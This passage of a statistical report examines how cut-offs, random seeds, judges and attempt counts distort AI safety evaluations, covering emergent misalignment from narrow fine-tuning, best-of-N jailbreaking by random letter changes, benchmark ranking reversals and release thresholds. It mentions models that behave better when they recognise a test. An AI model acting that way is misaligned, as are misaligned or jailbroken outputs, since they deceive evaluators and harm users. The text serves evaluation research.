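However, Du and colleagues found that performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below the tipping point of 2.2. Their results therefore show that an ability can be absent for a long time and then start to grow, but not that it arrives all at once. They disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest, because the two groups partly mean different things by "emergent".

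### When training runs split into two groups

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell a property of that size from an accident of that run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that failed and one that mostly succeeded.

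In such a case, a gradual change can produce a real jump. Suppose that five increasingly large models have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and that a model scores 80% if it learns the skill and zero if it doesn't. The average score over many training runs rises steadily from 8% to 72%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, and a 41% chance of finding that a larger model lacks the skill when a smaller one has it. The models on either side of a jump really do differ, but where the jump appears is largely luck.

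To check whether the clusters came from exact-match scoring, Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no cut-off. The two clusters remained. They did find one sudden change linked to size. The smallest models never succeeded, and the successful cluster appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs at that size still failed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

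They found a similar split in a real language model. They replaced some of the final weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values, then retrained 80 copies on news text with 10% exam questions. Across the copies, the distribution of loss on the exam answers had more than one peak. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. The training loss had only one peak, so this wasn't a general difference between good and bad runs. But the failing copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, and the successful cluster started at 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split may therefore reflect learning to take a multiple-choice test more than knowing the answers.

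Jumps can also occur within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds for each. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints, at a different point in training for each seed. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the improvement.

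This is some of the best evidence for a real jump, because it combines a continuous measure with an experiment on the model's internals. But the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" means within 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Baherwani and colleagues mainly tested one prompt at a time because the timing varied slightly between prompts. This variation means an average over many prompts can rise smoothly even if the model learns each one suddenly.

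### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still an open question which sudden changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

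False jumps are still easy to find in current models. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) gave a range of weak to mid-level models a task with multi-part answers. The exact-match score stayed near zero until one model crossed the threshold, while a graded score on the same task rose smoothly. In their theory, a model's chance of getting one part wrong shrinks in proportion to 1/λ^α, where λ is its scale. Requiring k parts to be right then multiplies the scale at which the ability becomes visible by k^(1/α). If α is 0.5, the ability would seem to appear at a scale 16 times as large for a four-part answer as for a one-part answer.

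### Sharp transitions in misalignment

The best-known sudden change in a disposition comes from Turner and colleagues' (2025) study of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. They used the simplest kind of adapter, which can push the model's internal activity in only one direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), their main result was that the adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition was visible in both the weights and the model's misbehavior.

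One way to find such a transition is to compare the directions from the adapter's weights at each step to its weights just before and just after. The cosine similarity of these two directions is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, and rises towards +1 if the path turns back on itself. This measurement uses neither a judge nor a cut-off, so scoring can't explain a sharp turn in the weights.

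Scoring could still explain why the behavior seemed to change suddenly, since Turner and colleagues used the 30/50 convention described in the previous section. The weights might change direction quickly while the scores fall slowly towards 30. In a 2025 study, Arnold and Lörch found that behavior changed well after a peak in the size of the gradients, which drive the changes to the weights. A cut-off would produce this delay if the scores started falling at the peak and crossed 30 only later. But the misbehavior might instead develop late, and telling which happened would require the raw scores.

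The choice of horizontal axis can also make a gradual relationship look like a jump. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose gradually as the training loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. In some cases, the loss dropped very quickly and then leveled off. If misalignment follows the loss in these cases, it will rise suddenly when plotted against training steps but not when plotted against the loss. The sudden rise over training steps is real, but it doesn't show that misalignment has a threshold of its own.

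### A false result that came from the data

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model can switch between aligned and misaligned behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the sequence with risky and safe swapped. During training, they regularly collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

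In the first results, training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign it. The model then stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice, so the safe examples seemed to have made it resistant.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers in their training data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again after realignment. They conclude in their abstract that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. Their detailed results support this less clearly, because they mainly describe the loss of immunity to renewed misalignment, and the caption of the corresponding graph still mentions quick realignment after the lengths were matched.

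This artifact came from the data, not from sorting scores into two categories. The model did produce fewer misaligned answers with the original data, but it was a mistake to attribute this to the safe content of the training answers, because the effect depended on their length. A mean score would probably have led to the same mistake, and trying other cut-offs wouldn't have revealed it.

Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade every answer from 0 to 100, yet they write that alignment lacks a continuous metric and that AI judges give binary verdicts. They turned the grades into a percentage of misaligned answers and published only that percentage, not the mean scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether the remaining spikes reflect sudden changes in the scores or many scores drifting past 30 at about the same time.

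Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce the transition found by Turner and colleagues. They saw a sharp turn in the weights around step 200, but it didn't match a change in misalignment and didn't recur in later phases. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, because the turn occurred in a run with the simplest adapter, while the misalignment rates they compare it with came from a run with a much larger one.

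*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training data changes how effectively it misaligns a model. The internal direction for misalignment also differed between models trained on advice and models trained on code. Removing the direction learned from insecure code made an advice-trained model more misaligned. A sharp transition seen with one training dataset may therefore not occur with another.

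### A procedure for testing a jump

An evaluator who sees a sudden rise in a misalignment rate can test it as follows:

1. Plot the raw scores. The graph should show the mean at each checkpoint beside the rate, and ideally the full distribution too. This doesn't help if the judge uses only the ends of its scale. If every answer scores either 10 or 90, the mean is just 90 minus 80 times the rate, so the two will always jump together. The evaluator then needs a finer measure, such as an average weighted by the judge's probabilities.
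2. Add answers and checkpoints near the jump. With 400 answers per checkpoint, a true rate of 0.1% will produce no misaligned answers at all about two times out of three, which makes a slow start look like a complete absence. With widely spaced checkpoints, any change looks sudden.
3. Repeat the training with other seeds and plot every run separately. If ten runs jump at ten different points, their average will rise smoothly and hide all ten jumps.
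4. Check whether the runs' scores form two peaks at the same checkpoint. If 20% of runs belong to the smaller group, five runs will miss it entirely a third of the time, and twenty runs about 1% of the time.
5. Move the cut-off. In the example with means of 60, 50, 40 and 30, the rate reaches 50% at the second checkpoint if the cut-off is 50 and at the fourth if it is 30. If the mean instead dropped from 60 to 20 in one step, cut-offs of 30, 40 and 50 would all show a rise of more than 80 percentage points at that step.
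6. Compare the training data before and after the jump, or between the conditions, for differences in length and format. Then repeat the training with matched data.

These checks lead to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The mean moves steadily, and the jump shifts when the cut-off moves | the scoring |
| The mean jumps as well, at the same checkpoint for every cut-off | a real change in the model |
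| Each run jumps at a different checkpoint, but the average over runs is smooth | a real change with random timing |
| The jump disappears when the training data have the same length and format | the data |

Training a model repeatedly takes the most compute of any step, but two or three runs can reveal an unstable result. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned eleven open models on insecure code with two different seeds and compared their mean alignment scores with those of models trained on secure code. Only two models were significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others were with just one. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more misaligned than its comparison model with one seed and slightly less with the other. These were mean scores, so repeated runs are needed even with a continuous measure.

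Establishing that there are two peaks takes more runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten training runs of an agent that learns where to click on a screen. Four runs had success rates around 0.09 and six around 0.80. The paper says that a dip test rejects a single peak, but the p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The gap looks large enough to justify more runs. Two peaks would still not prove that the trained models fall into two types. Showing that requires the taxometric tests described earlier.

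If a jump passes all these checks, the evaluator can look for its cause inside the model, as Baherwani and colleagues did by copying attention patterns between checkpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also recommends checking whether the jump appears across different prompts and subsets of the test. A jump that occurs with only one wording of the questions may reflect how the model processes that wording.

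### Why a false jump can still matter

A jump in the rate can matter even if the scores moved smoothly, because many consequences depend on a threshold. If instructions for making a weapon have 30 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets 99% of the steps right is far more dangerous than one that gets 90% right, and an all-or-nothing score reflects that difference better than average accuracy does.

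The same is true of misaligned answers if those below the cut-off are the ones that hurt people. When the mean score falls from 50 to 40 in the earlier example, the rate of misaligned answers rises from about 2% to 16%. Users of a model that gives a million answers a day would get about 159,000 misaligned answers instead of 23,000, a sevenfold increase, even if the graph of the mean looks smooth.

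The rate rose sharply even though the model changed gradually, and an evaluator could have anticipated the rise from the mean score. An evaluator who watched only the rate would have seen 0.1% and then 2%, and might have considered the model safe. But the mean had already fallen from 60 to 50. If it kept falling by 10 points per checkpoint, the rate would reach 16% at the next checkpoint and 50% at the one after. This forecast assumes that the trend continues and the spread of scores stays the same, so it can fail, especially if the model does change abruptly. Still, it gives the evaluator a reason to test more often before the rate looks alarming.

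## When a cut-off reverses a comparison

A cut-off can change which of two models looks safer. This happens when one model's scores are more spread out than the other's, so that more of its answers are harmless and more are severe. The number of attempts per prompt can also reverse a comparison, and sorting models into "high" and "low" groups can make a relationship appear where none exists.

### Two models that swap places

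Suppose a judge grades two models' responses for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's grades follow a bell curve. Model A's grades have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Model B's have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Cut-off | Model A's responses above it | Model B's responses above it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 60% |
| 45 | 31% | 31% |
| 50 | 16% | 23% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 4% |

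A looks more harmful than B at any cut-off below 45, and less harmful at any cut-off above it. An evaluator who reports only the rate at a cut-off of 30 will recommend B, and one who reports only the rate at 50 will recommend A.

To find out whether this can happen with two real models, an evaluator can plot the share of each model's responses that lies above every possible cut-off. If the two curves cross, the order changes at the crossing. If one model's curve is higher everywhere, no cut-off can reverse the order. Two bell curves with different standard deviations always cross exactly once, at

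c = (μ_A σ_B − μ_B σ_A)/(σ_B − σ_A)

where μ and σ are each model's mean and standard deviation. This point lies (μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B − σ_A) standard deviations above both means, which is 5/10, or half a standard deviation, in the example. If the means were 40 and 20 and the standard deviations 10 and 12, the curves would cross ten standard deviations above the means, where there are no responses. Reversals are therefore mainly a problem for models with similar means and different spreads.

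Comparing means doesn't fully solve the problem. B has the lower mean, but if damage grows with the cube of the grade, so that a grade of 80 means eight times as much damage as a 40, B does about 12% more damage on average. When the curves don't cross, no rescaling that keeps the grades in order can change which mean is higher.

More data can't show which model is safer here, because that depends on how much damage a response at each grade does, but it can show whether the curves really cross. Curves from small samples often cross by chance, even if the models are identical. With 100 responses from each model, the seven-point difference at a cut-off of 50 could easily be due to chance, and even with 400 an evaluator would detect it only about two times in three.

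### Percent proficient in schools

The best-documented example comes from American schools. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, states reported the percentage of students who were "proficient", meaning they scored above a cut-off on a test. People used these percentages to judge whether gaps between groups of students were closing. Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, criticized this reliance on a single percentage because both the size of a gap and its trend depend on where the cut-off is.

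*Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs* (Holland, 2002) compares two ways to measure the gap between two groups of students. (A CDF, or cumulative distribution function, gives the share of students at or below each score.) The vertical gap is the difference between the percentages of each group that score above a cut-off. The horizontal gap is the difference in points between the two groups' scores at the same percentile, such as the 30th. Holland showed that the two measures can easily lead to opposite conclusions about small changes, even if each group's whole distribution simply shifts by a few points.

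For example, suppose two groups have average scores of 50 and 42, both with a standard deviation of 10, and every student then gains 3 points. The horizontal gap is 8 points before and after, but the gap in the percentage above a cut-off can shrink, grow or stay the same:

| Cut-off | Gap before | Gap after | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 17.5 points | 12.3 points | narrowing |
| 47.5 | 30.8 points | 30.8 points | no change |
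| 60 | 12.3 points | 17.5 points | widening |

With a low cut-off, most of the stronger group has already passed, so the weaker group has more students who could still move above it. With a high cut-off, the stronger group has more students just below it. An evaluator would have the same problem checking whether a new model has narrowed the gap in harmful answers between English and Zulu prompts.

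Holland's remedy was to show the whole curves. *Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data* (Olson, 2002) describes such a graph for fourth-grade mathematics in one state. In 1996, more than half of the students from low-income families scored below the "basic" level, compared with about 23% of the others. By 2000 the figures were about 40% and 15%, so the gap between these percentages had barely changed. But the gap in scores at the 30th percentile had fallen from 26 points to 20. The graph showed a smaller gap at almost every point of the scale, which was more convincing evidence of improvement than either comparison alone.

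Another remedy converts each percentage back into standard deviations before subtracting. *Estimating Achievement Gaps* gives the formula, in which P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the two groups above the cut-off:

gap = Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂)

In the school example this gives 0.8 at every cut-off, before and after the gain. But it works only if both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. For models A and B, it makes A look 0.75 standard deviations more harmful at a cut-off of 30 and 0.25 less harmful at 50. This disagreement is a useful warning that one number can't describe the difference.

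A third approach uses only the order of the scores. *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) develops graphs and statistics that stay the same under any rescaling that preserves this order. One such statistic is the probability that a random response from A gets a higher grade than a random response from B, which is 59% in the example. It requires no cut-off, but it doesn't show that B gives about 30 times as many responses above 70.

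### Any failure in k attempts

The number of attempts can reverse a comparison in much the same way. Take 1,000 harmful prompts and two other models, C and D. Model C has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt. Model D gives a harmful answer half the time on 50 of the prompts and never on the other 950. An evaluator sends every prompt k times and counts it as failed if at least one answer is harmful. If the attempts are independent, the expected shares of failed prompts are

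C: 1 − 0.99^k

D: 0.05 × (1 − 0.5^k)

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts failed by C | Prompts failed by D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.0% |

C looks safer with up to four attempts, and D looks safer with five or more. With 100 attempts, C gives about 1,000 harmful answers spread over 634 prompts, while D gives about 2,500, all on the same 50 prompts.

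The rate for one attempt measures how often somebody who asks once gets a harmful answer. It's the better measure if each harmful answer does its own damage, as with insults. The rate for 100 attempts measures how many harmful requests a persistent user could get answered. It matters more if one success is enough, as with instructions for a weapon.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of jailbreaking GPT-4.1-mini on 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. On the first attempt, randomly changing letters and capitals succeeded less often than using a model trained to write adversarial text. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained model, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

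Feng and colleagues explain such reversals by how the chance of success varies between prompts. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For many attempts N, the share of prompts with at least one success is then approximately

1 − constant × N^(−α)

Each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the share of prompts that still hold out by 2^(−α), which is 0.76 if α is 0.4 and 0.5 if α is 1. A small α means that many prompts have a success rate close to zero, so the total rises slowly. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, and says that risk grows rapidly when α is small.)

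With 100 attempts per prompt, this method predicted the result at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Treating each prompt's observed rate as its true rate gave an error of 12 points. That simpler method goes wrong on rare failures because a prompt with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts, and the method then predicts that the prompt will never fail. But the beta distribution implies that every prompt eventually fails, so it cannot describe model D, which levels off at 5%.

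An any-of-k rate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail 63% of prompts when each is tried 100 times, the same rate as model C. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and show how much results can depend on the judge. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. Under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, every request succeeded at least once. When a language model judged the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions, only half of the requests did.

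In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed how many answers two jailbreaking methods could collect. One method led by 32 percentage points under the original settings and trailed by 50 under the new ones. The researchers also changed how that method searched, so nobody can tell how much of the reversal came from the number of answers.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the evaluation and reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rates. Reporting both would have shown the difference between C and D immediately. The report should also state whether the attempts were independent.

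### Safety benchmarks whose rankings change

Even with only three categories, a ranking can reverse depending on how the middle one is counted. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text, labels it as safe, controversial or unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses it in a strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Suppose 5% of one model's answers are unsafe and 10% are controversial, while 8% of another model's answers are unsafe and 2% are controversial. The first model looks worse in strict mode (15% against 10%) and better in loose mode (5% against 8%).

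Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much such rules matter. Thirteen open models answered every prompt from five safety benchmarks once, and each benchmark's scorer (its judge, instructions and cut-off) graded all the answers. On one set of prompts, a scorer that treats almost any answer as unsafe flagged 97% of the answers, while one that requires specific harmful details flagged about 12%.

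The rankings changed mostly in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions, and a medical model and another financial one each moved across six. These ranges exclude the scorer that flagged nearly everything, but they include changes of prompts as well as scorers. The scorers also differ in several ways, so the study can't show how much of the movement comes from the cut-off alone.

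Many of the disputed answers explained how something harmful works without giving usable steps, or refused and then discussed the topic anyway. This may be why agreement between the benchmarks varied so much by type of harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

Even rewording the judge's instructions can act like moving a cut-off. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge graded six models' answers to 400 HarmBench prompts. Under one version, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had a harmful rate of 3.9%. Under another, GPT-4.1's rate was 5.2% and Kimi's was 17.7%. Kimi evidently gave many more borderline answers, which the judge counted as harmful only under some versions. Most of the variation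 came from prompts about copyright, where the harmful rate changed by up to 40 percentage points, compared with less than 6 in every other category.

GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 actually swapped places. GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate under nine versions, Claude under two, and they tied under one. Claude's largest lead was only 1.8 points, so these two models are probably too close to rank. (Claude was also grading its own answers, which is a reason not to rely on its position.)

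Changing the judge can also reverse which model looks more vulnerable to attack. With one of the jailbreaking methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, keyword matching made Vicuna look slightly more vulnerable than Qwen3, at 78% against 72%. With the judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions, the figures were 32% for Vicuna and 50% for Qwen3.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, propose a test for reversals. It involves running two models under many reasonable settings, counting how often each scores higher, and dividing the smaller count by the number of settings. If the result is zero, the models' order never reverses. The same test works for cut-offs. At cut-offs of 30, 40, 50 and 60, model A has the higher harmful rate twice and model B twice, so the result is 0.5, the highest possible value.

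They applied it to three open models and five benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, different settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models, though one ranking appeared only with the most random answers. On TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness, one pair of models went against the majority order in 23 of 48 settings. But the test they applied ignores the size of the differences.

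### Rankings that held steady

Some of the same studies also found stable rankings. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all twelve versions of the instructions. Switching between two versions changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models on average. Zhang also reports that MiniMax M2 had a stable ranking as the safest model, but this is less certain because its order relative to GPT-4.1 changed in about half of the resampled datasets.

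When Li, Fan and Zhuang scored the models on TruthfulQA by the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, instead of by the text they wrote, the ranking was the same in all twelve settings. On ToxiGen, a test about hate speech, the same scoring method produced three different rankings, so the stable ranking on TruthfulQA doesn't make probabilities the better measure.

The EMERGE ranking of eight models also barely changed across fifteen combinations of cut-offs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) instead weighted each failure by how common that kind of harm is in the real world, which left the ranking of models unchanged. Such weights can reverse the order of two models only if each is safer than the other in at least one category of harm.

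### False effects in "high" and "low" groups

Cut-offs can change the order of real differences, and cutting two correlated predictors can also create an effect that doesn't exist. Maxwell and Delaney showed this for median splits in 1993, and Vargha and colleagues later showed that splitting only one of the predictors can be worse.

Suppose researchers want to know whether sycophantic models are more deceptive, and they also measure capability. In truth, deception depends on capability and not on sycophancy. Capability has a correlation of 0.70 with deception and 0.50 with sycophancy, so sycophancy has a correlation of 0.35 with deception (0.70 × 0.50), all of it due to capability. The researchers split capability and sycophancy at their medians and compare the four groups. If all three traits are bell-shaped, the averages, in standard deviations from the overall mean, are:

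| Capability label | Sycophancy label | Share of models | Average capability | Average deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 33% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| high | low | 17% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| low | high | 17% | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| low | low | 33% | −0.90 | −0.63 |

Among the "high capability" models, the sycophantic ones are more deceptive by 0.21 standard deviations, and the same is true among the "low capability" models. But the sycophantic models in each group are also more capable, which the labels don't show. The researchers might therefore conclude that sycophancy matters even when capability is equal, without having compared equally capable models.

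The size of the false effect depends on which variable the researchers split at a cut-off. The partial correlation in the table below is the correlation between sycophancy and deception after a linear adjustment for capability, and its true value is zero.

| What the researchers cut at the median | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| sycophancy only | 0 |
| both | 0.12 |
| capability only | 0.17 |

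Splitting capability scores at a cut-off creates the false effect, because the researchers need the full scores to remove capability's influence. Splitting sycophancy scores as well makes the false effect slightly smaller, because it weakens sycophancy's correlation with everything else.

MacCallum and colleagues give an example with the same three correlations in a sample of 100. In a regression on the uncut scores, the second predictor had a coefficient of 0.00. After they split both predictors, its effect became statistically significant (p = 0.02). Chance played some part in this result, because the effect was nearly twice as large as the formulas predict. In a typical study of this size, the false effect would be significant about 22% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. With 1,000 cases it would be significant about 97% of the time, so a larger sample makes the error more likely.

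This is a danger for studies of AI models because many traits change together as models become larger and newer. Researchers who analyze "large" and "small" models separately haven't removed the effect of size, and those who separate "old" and "new" models haven't removed the effect of release date. They should put the actual size or release date into a regression and check whether the relationship is curved. If they must use groups, dividing capability into five equal groups would reduce the false effect in the example from 0.17 to about 0.05.

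Continuous scores can also create false effects if they are unreliable. A capability score with a reliability of 0.64 would create the same false effect of 0.17 as splitting a perfectly reliable score at the median, because random error and the split weaken the score's correlations by the same amount. Researchers therefore need to know how reliably they measured a trait before claiming that a disposition matters independently of it.

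## Using a score to make a pass or fail decision

Whether to release a model and whether to apply a safeguard are yes-or-no decisions, so a company needs a cut-off to make them, but only after the evaluator has used the full scores to estimate how likely harm is. Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

Let p be the probability that a model will cause serious harm unless the company acts. If the company acts unnecessarily, this false alarm costs F. If it fails to act when it should have, this miss costs M. Acting then costs (1 − p) × F on average, and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

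p > F/(F + M)

Suppose a harmful release would do 100 units of damage, an unnecessary delay 25, and unnecessary monitoring 1. The company should delay the release if the probability of harm is above 20% (25/125), and add monitoring if it is above about 1% (1/101). It should therefore release a model with a 10% probability of harm, with monitoring. If the evaluator had recorded only "pass" or "fail", the company couldn't have made both decisions from the same result.

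The formula requires a probability, and a judge's score isn't one. In Sun and Zhang's memory test, for example, the same score corresponded to very different probabilities for different models. To turn a score into a probability, the evaluator has to check how often harm followed that score in the past, which is hard for kinds of harm that have never happened.

People can also disagree about the costs. In the example, a company that would bear only a tenth of the damage from a harmful release would calculate a cut-off for delay of 71% (25/35) instead of 20%. This is a good reason not to let a company set the cut-off from its own costs alone. If a miss would do a million times as much damage as a false alarm, the cut-off is about one in a million, and no ordinary test can show that a risk is that low.

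### A limit of 5% and 200 trials

A release rule might instead limit how often a behavior occurs, for example by allowing harmful answers in at most 5% of trials. The evaluator can only estimate the true rate from a sample. With 200 independent trials, the model passes if it gives harmful answers in ten or fewer.

A model with a true failure rate of 6% should fail this test, but it passes 34% of the time. A model with a true rate of 4% should pass, but it fails 18% of the time. The evaluator can run more trials, or set the pass mark below the limit to create a safety margin:

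| Trials | Failures allowed | Model at 6% passes | Model at 4% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 34% | 18% |
| 200 | 6 (3%) | 4% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 45 (4.5%) | 2% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 3% | 1% |

More trials reduce both errors, but a margin reduces one by increasing the other. With 200 trials, the margin makes the test reject most models with an acceptable rate of 4%. Combining a margin with more trials works better. With 1,000 trials and a margin of half a percentage point, the 4% model fails about as often as in the first row, but the 6% model passes only 2% of the time.

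The costs tell us how large the margin should be. Suppose that half of all models have a rate of 4% and half a rate of 6%. After x failures in 200 trials, the odds that the model is one of the worse ones are

p/(1 − p) = (0.06/0.04)^x × (0.94/0.96)^(200 − x)

This gives a probability of 16% after six failures, 23% after seven and 51% after ten. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 20%, so the evaluator should allow up to six failures. The mistakes then do as much harm, on average, as 0.43 false alarms per model tested, compared with 0.77 if the evaluator allows up to ten.

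However, the pass mark also depends on how common bad models are. If only one model in ten had the 6% rate, the same judgement of how bad each kind of mistake is would justify allowing eleven failures, one more than the limit itself. Developers and their critics may therefore agree on that judgement and still disagree about the pass mark.

A stricter approach requires the developer to show that the model's failure rate is below the limit. If the limit is 5%, the developer can show this with 95% confidence only if the model fails at most four of 200 trials, which it will do reliably only if its true failure rate is about 1% or lower. If the limit is 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

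Evaluators lose information if they reduce each test to a pass or fail before combining the results. If a model passes two tests with three failed trials in each, there is a 0.3% chance that it is one of the worse models, but with ten failed trials in each, the chance is 53%. If a developer can also repeat a failed 200-trial test until the model passes, a model with a 6% failure rate has a 71% chance of passing within three attempts. Evaluators should decide in advance when to retest, and should pool the trials from every attempt.

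These calculations treat the failures as correctly labeled. In practice, a 5% limit also requires keeping the judge and the cut-off on its scores fixed, since changing either can move the rate by more than the margin.

### What Anthropic's thresholds measure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). They cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The policy defines most of them in words. The first, for example, applies to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

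All four thresholds concern what AI systems can do or how people use them. Even the threshold for misaligned AI depends on how much people rely on the systems, what the systems can access, and whether they are capable of sabotage. A deceptive model with little ability or access would therefore not cross it, even though a perfectly honest model could.

Dispositions matter at a later stage, when a developer has to argue that a model beyond a capability threshold is safe. Anthropic lists evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users as one likely part of that argument, alongside monitoring and restrictions on what models can do. The policy has capability thresholds but no disposition thresholds that limit how often a model may, for example, deceive someone.

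Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades this part of the assessment in words, calling unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker grades into a stronger one is reasonable if the evidence behind them is fairly independent, but much less so if one mistake could undermine all four claims.

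Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A pass or fail result would probably have hidden this change. But nobody outside the company can tell what probability "low" stands for, so it's hard to show that the estimate is wrong.

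A numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of deceptive answers, would be easier for outsiders to check, provided they had the prompts and access to the model. It could also give false comfort, because a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could stay below a 5% limit in testing and exceed it in use. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

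### Two results close to a line

The best-documented disputes about a threshold concern automated R&D, which is a capability rather than a disposition, but the statistical problem is the same. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument and found it inadequate. The survey had a small sample and coarse response options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests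 of the model.

Under the current policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold for automated R&D in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before.
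- The rate is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

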